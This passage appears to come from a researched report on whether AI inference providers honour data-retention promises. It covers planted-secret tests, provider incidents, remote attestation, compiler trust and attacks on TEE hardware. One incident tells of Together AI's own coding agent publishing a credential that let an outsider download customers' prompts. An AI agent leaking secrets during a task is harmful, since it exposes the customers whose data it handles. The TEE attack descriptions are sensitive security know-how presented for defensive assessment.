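Three days after Dragos published, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-data-retention list. (An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model.) Researchers had flagged some of the providers concerned, and OpenRouter removed further endpoints as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of broken promises. OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems, that it would run similar tests regularly, and that it would require validation before restoring an endpoint to the list. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter named its three providers, and they may not be the same three.

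None of these figures is a failure rate for the industry, because the team chose which services to test and a single provider could account for a large share of the prompts.

Together AI, an American provider, gave one of the more detailed explanations. Its *Security event* says the incident involved some prompts that customers sent in June and July 2026. Faisal (2026) recounts in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing, with what it says was authorisation, and kept them in a private online store. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for that store into public code, and an outsider used it to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

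The Chinese developer MiniMax replied on 24 November. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a news digest from the anoni.net community, MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in a security log and automatically opened some of them. The affected requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as zero-retention. MiniMax switched the system off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the saved links. Apart from the links being opened, it found no sign in the requests it examined that prompts or answers had reached outsiders.

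Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was less reassuring and advised people who had used three of those models on its platform to treat any secrets in their prompts as exposed. The difference matters to a customer deciding whether to replace every password. MiniMax's account of what it found is also testimony, and it comes from the company with the most to lose, but it is specific enough that someone with access to the logs could check it.

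A separate case came to light earlier in November. Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, ran some of its AI features through the provider Fireworks AI, which had explicitly promised in their contract to retain no data. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Notion's notice that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". In October, attackers had reached Fireworks through a cloud company that ran some of its development machines, and taken transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most could not be attributed.

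Notion is a much larger customer than a clinic and had the promise in writing, but it did not learn that Fireworks was keeping data until it was investigating the theft. The chance of discovery in the earlier calculation seems to have been very low until the theft raised it.

Together and MiniMax describe data that ended up in two side systems, a set of test samples and a security log. An employee who wrote "we retain nothing" with the main service in mind could easily have forgotten both. A clinic could therefore get more from its contract by asking for a promise that names security logs, test samples, backups and subcontractors. Customers also need to read account settings carefully. On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes only the providers that train on customers' data, so a request can still go to a provider that stores the data without training on it. Customers have to use a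 separate setting to exclude those providers.

Some providers certainly lost business when they were found out. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day but sent none after 11 November, the month Phala disclosed a breach. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic. If other providers now expect tests like Moore's, their promises should be somewhat better evidence than they were in October.

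### What a planted secret can detect

If someone uses a secret planted in a prompt, such as an AWS key, then a person or program almost certainly obtained the prompt's contents, because nobody guesses an AWS key by accident. The use of the secret doesn't show why they obtained it. A thief, a curious employee and an automatic scanner for malicious links can all open the same planted link, and Dragos had to tell them apart by what they did next.

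A test in which nobody uses a planted secret is much weaker evidence. Suppose that if a provider stores the clinic's prompts, there is a 30% chance that someone will use a secret before the test ends. A provider that stores nothing will always pass, and one that stores everything will pass 70% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the provider stores nothing by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. That is only slightly better than the bare promise. Sending more prompts helps catch a thief who tries one key in ten, but it won't expose an archive that nobody opens or a provider that trains a model on the prompts without ever following a link. A provider that learned to recognise the test prompts could also handle them more carefully than the rest.

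Dragos recommends that developers plant such secrets in what they send and treat any use of them as an incident. A clinic could afford to do the same by inventing a patient, putting a unique link in the notes and waiting for someone to open it. If nobody did, the clinic still wouldn't know whether its real patients' notes were gone.

### System cards, safety policies and transparency scores

Companies also publish a great deal about their models. The longest documents are usually *system cards*, reports that accompany the release of a new model. They grew out of the much shorter "model cards" that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, which listed a model's intended uses and its performance on different groups of people. A system card typically reports the model's scores on tests of ability and how often it complies with harmful requests. It also covers whether the model could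 help someone make weapons or attack computers, what safeguards the company added, and sometimes what outside testers found.

Published safety policies describe what a company plans to do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all describe levels of dangerous ability, tests for whether a model has reached them, and the protections the company intends to have in place if the model has. The companies write these policies themselves and can revise them.

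California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. As enacted, it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a single fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, measures how much companies disclose. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each item a company disclosed adequately. The indicators cover how a company builds a model (including the data and computing power), the model's properties and risks, and how it is distributed and used. Some companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers gathered public information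 on the rest.

IBM scored 95, followed by Writer at 72 and AI21 Labs at 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40, though part of the fall may come from new indicators and companies in the index. The companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release.

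A high score means that a company has disclosed a lot, but its model may still be bad and its disclosures may be false. A provider can earn credit for publishing a clear retention policy and then break it. IBM's 95 gives the clinic reason to expect answers to many of its questions, but very little reason to expect correct doses.

Disclosures are more useful when an outsider can check them. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for its model Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. The ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta had published the weights of the standard version, so LMArena could test that version too, and it ranked far lower. If Meta had published a longer description of the model instead of the weights, outsiders could not have measured the gap.

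The clinic's provider could describe its dosing tests at several levels of detail. "We test rigorously for medical safety" is too vague to refute. "M made 4 dangerous errors in 5,000 questions" is specific, but the clinic still has to take the provider's word for it. If the provider also publishes the questions, the marking rules and the exact version of M, the clinic's pharmacist can repeat the test. A careless provider would probably hesitate to publish that much, so publication is good evidence of care even if the pharmacist never repeats the test. Fifty more pages about the provider's commitment to safety would hardly change the odds, because a careless provider could write them too.

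Incident notices can also be checked. Together's notice lists the affected models and the main dates of the requests. The researchers who planted the five decoys can compare these details with their own records of when they sent the decoys and to which models.

### When a company's word is enough

Kang (2026) argues in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that a retention agreement states a policy but gives users no evidence that the provider's software enforces it. Kang develops a technical alternative and so has a reason to stress this problem, but the events of November support the objection. That doesn't mean customers should check everything.

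Checking a promise costs money, and most promises aren't worth checking. Suppose the clinic thinks there is a 5% chance that the provider keeps the clinic's requests. If the requests contain only staff rotas and a leak would cost $10,000, the expected loss is $500, so a $30,000 inspection isn't worth it. If they contain patients' notes and a leak would cost $2 million, the expected loss is $100,000, and the inspection may be worth paying for.

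Reputation is a reasonable substitute for inspection when customers can see failures for themselves, such as slow answers or frequent outages. Like Hardin's self-interested motive, though, it does little to stop a provider from secretly keeping requests. Contracts help with hidden failures mainly after they happen. They can give the clinic the right to compensation, to prompt notice and to end the contract, which are useful even if the provider's promise turns out to be false.

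Companies also have good reasons for not publishing everything. Competitors could copy a training method or a set of hidden instructions, and attackers could use details of the safeguards to get around them. A system card that explained exactly how a model had helped with a dangerous experiment would itself be dangerous. Even Dragos withheld the names of the breached providers, and the Feishu finding was so persuasive because the team had kept most of the link secret. This kind of secrecy isn't evidence of bad faith, but a customer who can't see the evidence has no grounds for the confidence it would have provided, even when there is a good reason to withhold it.

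Customers can reduce the number of companies they have to believe. Dragos advises those who use an intermediary to choose the companies behind it themselves and to avoid resale marketplaces. Dealing directly with the company that runs the model exposes the least data, although that company can still share data or suffer a breach. In the tests, one large American provider was still revisiting a secret link more than two months after a single request. A clinic could instead run a model on its own computer, but it would be limited to models whose weights it can obtain. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for this costs $6,950. For most teams, Dragos considers self-hosting suitable only for their most sensitive work.

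Some providers are trying to make their promises checkable. The Canadian company Cohere plans to publish the source code that serves its models in one of its products, Kerner reports, so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak customers' data. An auditor could read the code to find out what it would do with a patient's notes, but the clinic would still need evidence that Cohere's machines are running that code.

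## How attestation shows what code is running

Remote attestation can provide evidence of what code a machine is running. Before a clinic sends a patient's notes to an AI provider, the provider's machine produces a signed report on the software it has loaded. The clinic's software compares the report with what the clinic expects and doesn't send the notes if they differ.

Encryption protects data on a disk or on its way across the internet, but the system has to decrypt that data before a model can process it. Homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic judge in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) that it cannot yet handle AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. The paper sets out how to build an inference service inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). The hardware keeps a TEE's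 memory out of reach of the machine's operating system and switches off the debugging tools that would let someone watch a program run. The designers assume that an attacker controls everything on the machine outside the TEE.

### Who checks whom

The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it for information only, although people often call it an internet standard. In one of its examples, a healthcare system sends health records to a computer only after confirming that the computer is in a good state.

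The machine being checked is the *attester*, and its signed claims about itself are the *evidence*. A *verifier* compares the evidence with *reference values*, the measurements that acceptable software should have. The *relying party* decides what to do with the result. Here the provider's server is the attester and the clinic is the relying party. The chip maker is an *endorser*, which vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly. The software's publisher usually supplies the reference values.

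Birkholz and colleagues describe a "passport" arrangement, in which the server sends its evidence to a verifier, gets a result and shows it to each customer. In a "background check", the clinic receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier, as an employer might check a job applicant's degree with the university. The clinic can also run the verifier on its own computer. Whoever runs the verifier can approve anything, so if the provider runs it, the clinic still has to take the provider's word.

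### Measuring the software

When a server starts, the first code to run sits in read-only memory. It hashes the next program, the bootloader, before running it. The bootloader then hashes the core of the operating system (the kernel), and the kernel can hash the program that serves the model. Each hash goes into a register, a small store in the hardware, by this rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

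H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The register resets to zero when the machine restarts, and software can change it only through this rule. Because each program is recorded in the register before it runs, a malicious program can add to the record but can't remove itself from it.

Real hashes are too laborious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash, H(n), which is the remainder after dividing n by 97. "Joining" means writing two-digit numbers side by side. Suppose the bootloader, kernel and model server hash to 42, 17 and 80. Someone then changes one file in the kernel so that it copies patients' notes, and the kernel's hash becomes 18.

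| Step | Original software | Altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 00 | 00 |
| Add bootloader | 0042 → 42 | 0042 → 42 |
| Add kernel | 4217 → 46 | 4218 → 47 |
| Add model server | 4680 → 24 | 4780 → 27 |

The clinic expects 24 and gets 27, so it sends nothing. The result also depends on the loading order, so loading the original model server before the original kernel would give 53.

The toy hash is easy to cheat. After altering the kernel, the attacker could keep changing the model server until its hash came to 77, and the register would end at 24 again. With only 97 possible values, this would take about a hundred attempts. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10^77 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different program produce a chosen value.

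Some processors hash a virtual machine's starting memory page by page instead of using this sequence of programs, but changing a file still changes the final value.

### From the report to the patient's notes

A typical exchange between the clinic and the server goes like this:

1. The clinic's software picks a random number that it has never used before and sends it to the server.
2. A program inside the TEE creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in the isolated memory.
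3. The hardware signs a report containing the register's value, the clinic's random number and the public key. It signs with a secret key that belongs to the chip.
4. The clinic's software checks the signature and the chip maker's certificate for the signing key. It then checks that the random number is its own and that the register's value matches a reference value.
5. The clinic encrypts the notes with the public key in the report. Only the program inside the TEE has the private key that decrypts them.

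Each check prevents a particular fraud. The certificate stops the provider from writing its own report and signing it with a key it made up. The random number stops it from saving a genuine report, changing the software and continuing to show customers the old report. The public key stops it from getting a genuine report from a machine running the expected software while collecting the notes on another machine. This is why Birkholz and colleagues require a secure link between evidence and the machine it describes.

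A service can use a TEE and still leave out the last step. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement in which the provider's ordinary servers decrypt each question and pass it into the TEE. This can keep the model's weights secret, but the provider can read every question. The clinic should ask where its questions are decrypted, because a provider can truthfully say "we run in a TEE" under either arrangement.

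### What gives the matching value its meaning

A match with 24 shows that the server loaded the program with that measurement. Someone has to read the program to find out whether it copies patients' notes.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that everyone involved should be able to inspect the source code of the program inside the TEE. They describe one option in which the model's owner and the cloud company share the code with each other. This lets the two companies check on each other, but the clinic can't see the code. Publishing the code lets the clinic, or an expert it hires, read it as well.

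The hardware measures the compiled program, which is the version a machine can run, not the source code. A provider that compiles the code itself could add a few lines that nobody else sees. Two people who compile the same source can ordinarily get different files because of a timestamp, a folder name or the order in which the tools read the files. A *reproducible build* removes these differences, so an outsider can compile the published source and compare its measurement with the one in the report. The packaging must be reproducible too, since one different timestamp in the final package changes the measurement. If a build isn't reproducible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, but this is slower and relies more on judgement.

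The provider could also cheat by publishing clean code but giving the clinic the reference value of a special build that logs the clinic's questions. Every check in the exchange would pass. A *transparency log*, a public list that people can add to but can't quietly edit, makes this much harder to hide. If the clinic's software accepts only measurements on the list, the special build's measurement has to be there too, where anyone can ask what it is.

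Many logs use a Merkle tree to make edits detectable. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single top hash covers the whole list. To prove that an entry is on a list of a million, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes. Someone who saved last week's top hash can check that this week's list still contains every old entry unchanged. An operator could still show different lists to different people, so users need to compare the top hashes they receive. Miller points out that a log also lets auditors work out later which code was running on a particular day.

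A provider can still publicly log a bad program, so someone has to review the changes in every update. Each update also changes the measurement, so a provider that updates weekly produces 52 new values a year. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI employee, includes software updates among the difficulties of such systems. If nobody reviews the changes, the clinic's software approves whatever the provider releases.

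### Graphics chips and weights

Large models run mostly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once and are separate from the main processor, so the notes have to travel between chips. Some GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, have their own isolated mode and produce their own signed reports. The program on the main processor can check the GPU's report before sending the GPU any data, and can encrypt what it sends. The clinic then relies on both the processor's maker and the GPU's maker.

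Other GPUs have no such mode. The main processor can reserve the GPU for the program in the TEE, but data travels between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this setup is not fully secure. Their paper does not cover the connections between GPUs, which matter when a model is too big for one GPU.

Measuring the program doesn't necessarily identify the model's weights. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program in the TEE is a general-purpose loader that can run many models. Its measurement is the same whichever model it loads, so the clinic can't tell from a report on the loader alone whether it is getting M or something cheaper. To identify the model, the loader can hash the weight file and add the result to the register. If M's weights hash to 63 in the toy example, the register goes from 24 to 38 (the remainder of 2463). A file that hashed to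 64 would give 39. The loader could instead contain M's hash and refuse any other file, in which case the loader's own measurement identifies M. The provider's hidden instructions and the rule for choosing the next token need similar treatment.

Model developers also use attestation to protect their weights. The developer, here the relying party, can give a cloud company an encrypted copy of the weights and keep the key in a separate service, which releases it only to a machine with an acceptable report. The weights are only as secure as the rule for releasing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an intruder with an administrator's account could edit that rule and decrypt the weights without breaking any hardware. Running the key service inside a TEE prevents this, but such a service is harder to build. Both versions protect the weights, but the clinic still cannot tell which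 weights they are.

### Which systems exist

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, in service since October 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes the software its servers run and lists the measurements in a public log. A user's device encrypts a request only to servers whose software is in the log. Researchers can run the published software on a Mac, and Apple has released source code for some parts of it.

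Meta's Private Processing, also in service, lets WhatsApp's AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, work on private chats. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* promises that "unauthorized entities" cannot change the code in the TEE. Meta decides what is authorised, so outsiders need to know which code it has authorised. The paper says they can verify this through attestation combined with other mechanisms.

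*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a 2025 article on the forum LessWrong, listed Apple, Google and Meta as having such systems in production. It also noted that neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds, so an outsider could confirm that a server was running a particular published program but might have to take the compiled program apart to learn what it did. The privacy claims of Google's system, Private AI Compute, are difficult to verify because Google has released neither the source code nor the compiled program for inspection, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that presents an open alternative.

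Cohere has added encrypted inference to Model Vault and plans to publish the product's serving code. Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice make private inference a selling point. Miller estimates that TEE providers together handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes a design but gives customers nothing to check. *OpenPcc* also criticizes it as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) describes a different Anthropic project from September 2026, which stores business customers' data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. This gives customers control of the stored data, but attestation concerns the program that reads it.

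OpenAI is further along but has not opened its system to everyone. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across a customer's requests without showing the contents to staff. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The announcement said that OpenAI's staff have no copy of the customer's keys, but it gave customers no way to check this. It also promised a technical white paper, which OpenAI has since published.

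Private Inference, which OpenAI began testing with a small group of customers on 25 November, is supposed to provide such a check. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it processes requests in "attested confidential environments" whose security others can verify. It was still in alpha testing, so a clinic outside the test can't yet ask OpenAI for a report. There was no date for general release and, according to 凤凰网, no price.

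### What a valid report proves

Suppose the clinic gets a valid report and the value is 38. If the hardware works as its maker promises and the signing keys are still secret, the clinic has learned that:

- a genuine chip signed the report after the clinic chose its random number;
- the isolated environment started with the software and weights whose combined measurement is 38;
- that environment holds the private key that can decrypt the clinic's question.

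If the program also signs its answer with a key from the report, the clinic can tell that the answer came from inside the TEE. This is good evidence for two of the provider's four claims, identity and execution. It becomes evidence for the data handling claim once someone has read the code and found that it keeps no data.

The report describes only what the machine loaded, so it may not reflect problems that arise later. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a running program may take control of it without changing the register, as an attacker did at NEAR AI in November 2026.

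A program can also send data elsewhere by design. The LessWrong article warns that users of these systems still have to trust network operators and abuse-monitoring systems as well as the hardware. OpenAI's retention policy makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for human review. A program with such an exception in its code would still produce a valid report.

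Like any proof of execution, the report does not show whether M gets doses right. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this when they describe systems verified to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

### Thompson's compiler

Even reading all the source code may not be enough. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, is itself a program that someone has to compile. Thompson showed how to hide an attack in it:

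1. Alter the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that always works. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will find the trick.
2. Alter the compiler again so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both alterations.
3. Compile this version, install it, and delete both alterations from the source.

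The source code of both programs is now clean. But the installed compiler adds the alterations to every new copy of itself, and every new copy adds the password to the login program. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

A reproducible build doesn't rule out a corrupted compiler. If fifty people compile the clinic's model server with the same corrupted compiler, they all get the same corrupted program. Its measurement matches the log and the hardware's report, even though the source code contains nothing malicious.

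In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), David A. Wheeler proposed a partial remedy: compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and the process is reproducible, this should produce an exact copy of it. A mismatch needs explaining. The test misses tampering only if the second compiler contains a matching trick, which is much less likely if different people wrote it. In 2023, developers of the Guix software system took another approach and built their tools up from a 357-byte program, which is short enough to read.

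Attackers usually have easier options than Thompson's attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that tools for building programs for Intel's TEEs were downloaded from the maker's website over an unencrypted connection. Someone with access to the network could have replaced the tools in transit.

Thompson pointed out that the same trick would work at lower levels, down to a processor's microcode, which is the level of the hardware that signs attestations. The clinic can't compile a processor, so it accepts the maker's certificate. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a *root of trust*, which somebody has to vouch for because no other part of the system produces evidence about it.

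The clinic also needs to know what software the verifier is running. The verifier can attest to its own software first, but then another program has to check that report. The checking ends at a program or key that someone installed in advance and decided to trust. If the clinic checks the provider's reports with an app that the provider wrote, it is still trusting the provider.

### Is it better to trust the chip maker?

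The clinic no longer has to trust every employee who can log into the provider's servers, but it still has to trust the makers of the processor and GPU, the compiler and its own verifier.

This is probably a good exchange for the clinic. A chip maker sells to thousands of companies and has little to gain from one clinic's notes. It would generally need the provider's help to get them, so the two companies would have to conspire, whereas previously the provider could have acted alone. The remaining pieces, such as the source code and the compiler, can also be public, and a flaw that one researcher finds in them can be fixed for everyone.

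Most of the benefit comes from reducing the risk of dishonesty, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the provider would secretly keep the notes if it could, and a separate 3% chance that its software leaks them by mistake. The clinic's total risk is about 12.7%. With attestation, a dishonest provider also has to defeat the chips, the build or the verifier. If it has a 5% chance of doing so, the risk from dishonesty falls to 0.5% and the total to about 3.5%, most of it from honest mistakes.

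But this assumes that outsiders have read the code. If nobody has, the dishonest provider can include the copying in the published program and still pass every check, so the risk returns to 12.7%. Paying someone to read the code may therefore protect the clinic more than a better chip would.

Attestation gives less assurance when one company fills several roles. Amazon designs the hardware behind its Nitro TEEs and also runs the machines. Apple designs the chips, writes the software, operates the servers and makes the phone that checks them, so its users have to trust Apple with or without attestation. The public log still helps them, because Apple could not secretly change its server software without building a back door into its own hardware or phones.

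The provider's physical control of the machines is a more serious objection. Birkholz and colleagues note that someone who has a device in hand has more ways to attack it, and researchers have extracted signing keys from server chips on a workbench. Failures can also affect more customers, because someone with stolen signing keys could send false reports to any customer who still accepts those keys, while a corrupt employee at one provider endangers that provider's customers.

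Attestation can help even when the provider is honest. The LessWrong article mentions the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit, which compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million users' chats. A provider may intend to delete its customers' conversations and then receive a court order to keep them. If the only program that can read the conversations doesn't save them, the provider has no stored chats to hand over. The court could order the provider to install a different program, but the new program would have a different measurement, so the clinic's software could refuse to send the next patient's notes.

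## What audits and break-ins of attested AI services have found

A clinic that relies on attestation trusts the software that the hardware measured and the chip that signed the report, and outsiders have attacked both. Meta had a security company look for flaws in WhatsApp's system before launch, and Daniel Kang's research group compared six attested AI systems. In November 2026, intruders broke into two providers of private inference. Several research teams have also attacked the chips in laboratories.

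These efforts support different conclusions. Hired auditors can study one system in detail, but their findings may not apply to others. Comparing several systems can show that the same mistakes recur. A break-in proves that a flaw could be exploited in practice, but it reveals only the flaw the intruder chose. A laboratory attack shows what is possible and roughly what it costs, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done it to a paying customer.

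### The WhatsApp audit

Meta designed Private Processing to keep WhatsApp messages secret even from Meta. The findings of the audit appeared in April 2026 in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. The auditors found 28 issues. Eight were of high severity, meaning that an attacker could have used them to get around the system's privacy guarantees. Four of the flaws show what went wrong:

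| Gap | Promise it defeated |
|---|---|
| The measurement left out some settings that the software read as it started | The report identifies all the code that is running |
| The measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware to its operating system | The host cannot reach the protected memory |
| Users' devices accepted the patch level that the firmware reported, without checking it against AMD's signed certificate | The machine has the latest security fixes |
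| Reports contained nothing fresh from the user's device | The report describes the machine that is answering now |

The settings and the hardware tables fit the most common pattern, in which a program depends on data that the hardware never measures. With the toy hash, the clinic would see 24 whether that data was harmless or malicious, and it would send the patient's notes either way. The hardware measured WhatsApp's program correctly, but an insider at Meta could have changed what the program did without changing its measurement.

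The missing freshness check made other break-ins worse. Trail of Bits points out that breaking into a TEE once is usually much easier than keeping control of it. Without a fresh value in each report, an attacker who had broken in once could have shown users the same old report indefinitely, and they would have sent the attacker their messages. The random number in the clinic's exchange with its provider prevents this.

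Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four. For instance, each attestation report now contains a random value from the user's connection, and tampering with the hardware tables now changes the measurement. Meta chose not to fix the other eight, all low-severity or informational, and explained why in an appendix to the public audit report.

The audit therefore left WhatsApp's users better protected. It also gives reason to worry about unaudited services, because Trail of Bits expects other TEE systems to contain similar flaws. Testers could have caught many of the flaws in WhatsApp's system by feeding it malicious inputs and making parts of it misbehave.

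Fixing the flaws that one team of auditors found did not remove every weakness. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarised research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. With all seven, an attacker could divert the connection, so that a user's device checked a genuine server but encrypted its data for a compromised one. This is possible because the report identifies the software but not the particular server. SC Media names Private Processing among the affected systems. The flaw lies in the protocol, so it is hard to blame on careless programming, and it suggests that tying a report to the right machine is harder than the clinic's five-step exchange makes it look.

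### Six systems compared

In *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, Kang's group audited and compared six systems that use TEEs for AI inference and found nine recurring classes of failure. According to Kang, verification could succeed with the wrong model, with unchecked generation settings, or without evidence that the processor and the graphics chip had worked on the same answer.

All three failures break the promise about execution. Suppose the clinic's pharmacist tested M with settings that make it always choose the most likely token. If the provider later increases the randomness, M's doses may become less reliable, but a check that ignores the settings will still pass.

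The comparison makes it unlikely that the WhatsApp flaws were just one company's bad luck, but six systems are too few to estimate a failure rate. Kang also has an interest in the result, because the group is developing Confine, which uses mathematical proofs to cover some of what attestation leaves out.

However, a volunteer review from August 2026, Juraj Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, found much the same. It traces a question from the AI service Venice to machines run by the provider Phala. Bednar had written a program that encrypts questions to Venice and wanted to know what the encryption achieved. The encryption ended at a gateway, which decrypted the question and passed it on towards the machine with the model. The gateway was attested and checked the next machine's attestation report. But none of the reports covered the model's weights or the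 software that served it, so Venice's customers had no proof of which model was answering.

The gateway also ran a development version of its software, and its settings allowed error logs that could expose fragments of failed requests. Even so, Bednar thought customers got "substantially more evidence" from this arrangement than from an ordinary provider's promise not to log.

### Two break-ins

Phala runs all its models in TEEs, but in November 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had been able to read customers' requests. Miller explains that the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE, and that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. This configuration broke the promise that nobody outside the TEE could read a request. Miller writes that a TEE "used properly" should have stopped the theft, and that Phala was apparently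 one of the three providers OpenRouter dropped after the planted-secret tests.

Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that some of Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in a development mode. Bednar had noticed the development version at the gateway in August, but that may have been a separate fault.

At NEAR AI the flaw was in the attested software. The company's *Security Incident Report* (2026) traces the break-in to a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models on its servers. The vulnerability let an outsider run code on one server, and on 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. Miller adds that NEAR AI had never set the password that should protect SGLang's administrative functions. It relied on another of its programs to keep outsiders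 away from them, and that program also had a bug.

NEAR AI's attestation would presumably have looked normal throughout. The claim about data handling failed even though the claim about identity was true. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the protected environment.

The intruder also did damage unrelated to TEEs, downloading account details for about 100 users and taking data, including chat histories, from 18 AI agents on an older system that ran outside the TEE. A clinic that chooses a provider for its attested service should ask which of the provider's other systems hold the clinic's data.

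In both break-ins the hardware worked as designed, which shows that an attacker who wants customers' requests may not need to attack the chips. Two cases are too few to show how often attested services fail, especially as other intruders may have gone unnoticed.

### What volunteer reviewers missed

NEAR AI publishes the code and configuration of its confidential service so that anyone can inspect them. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every version released since July. By Miller's account, its reviewers noticed in August that SGLang's control functions required no password. In September they noted that only NEAR AI's own program stood between those functions and the outside world. They missed the bug in that program and didn't notice that one of the functions could run an outsider's code. If NEAR AI had set a password in August, the attack would probably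 have failed.

Reviewers overlooked a flaw at Venice for longer. In November a security researcher who uses the name KTibow reported that Venice's encryption did not cover the key that protects its answers. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could have read the answers, which end-to-end encryption is supposed to prevent. Volunteers had written four reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar.

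People who read the same code with the same questions in mind tend to miss the same things. If whatever hid the flaw from one reviewer also hid it from the others, four reviews were little more likely to find it than one. By comparison, four independent reviews, each with a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, would all miss it only about 6% of the time.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, which the firm zkSecurity carried out in 2025. It covered dstack, an open-source framework for running programs in TEEs that Phala and NEAR AI both build on. Miller knows of no private inference provider that offers rewards for reporting flaws in the software. So far, a few volunteers have done most of the code reading in their spare time.

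### Attacks on the chips

Researchers have also broken the hardware's protections, mostly by getting physical access to a server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built for under $1,000, that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The researchers used the device to extract signing keys from Intel server chips that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date.

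Anyone with such a key can forge reports, which defeats the most basic guarantee of attestation. Chuang and colleagues also passed the check for Nvidia's graphics chips while running the work without protection, by presenting another computer's report as their own. They extracted a program's secret key from a protected machine with one of AMD's newest chips.

When the processors encrypt memory, the same data produces the same result each time, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte on the newer server chips. Intel has indicated that no software update can change the encryption on current chips.

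The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports on a more recent and even cheaper attack, which uses a device that researchers built for under $200. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief access to the machine to insert the device. The attack works because the processor can't detect when encrypted data in memory is out of date. On an up-to-date Intel system, the researchers overwrote the measurement that a protected machine reports, so a machine under an attacker's control could pass the customer's check.

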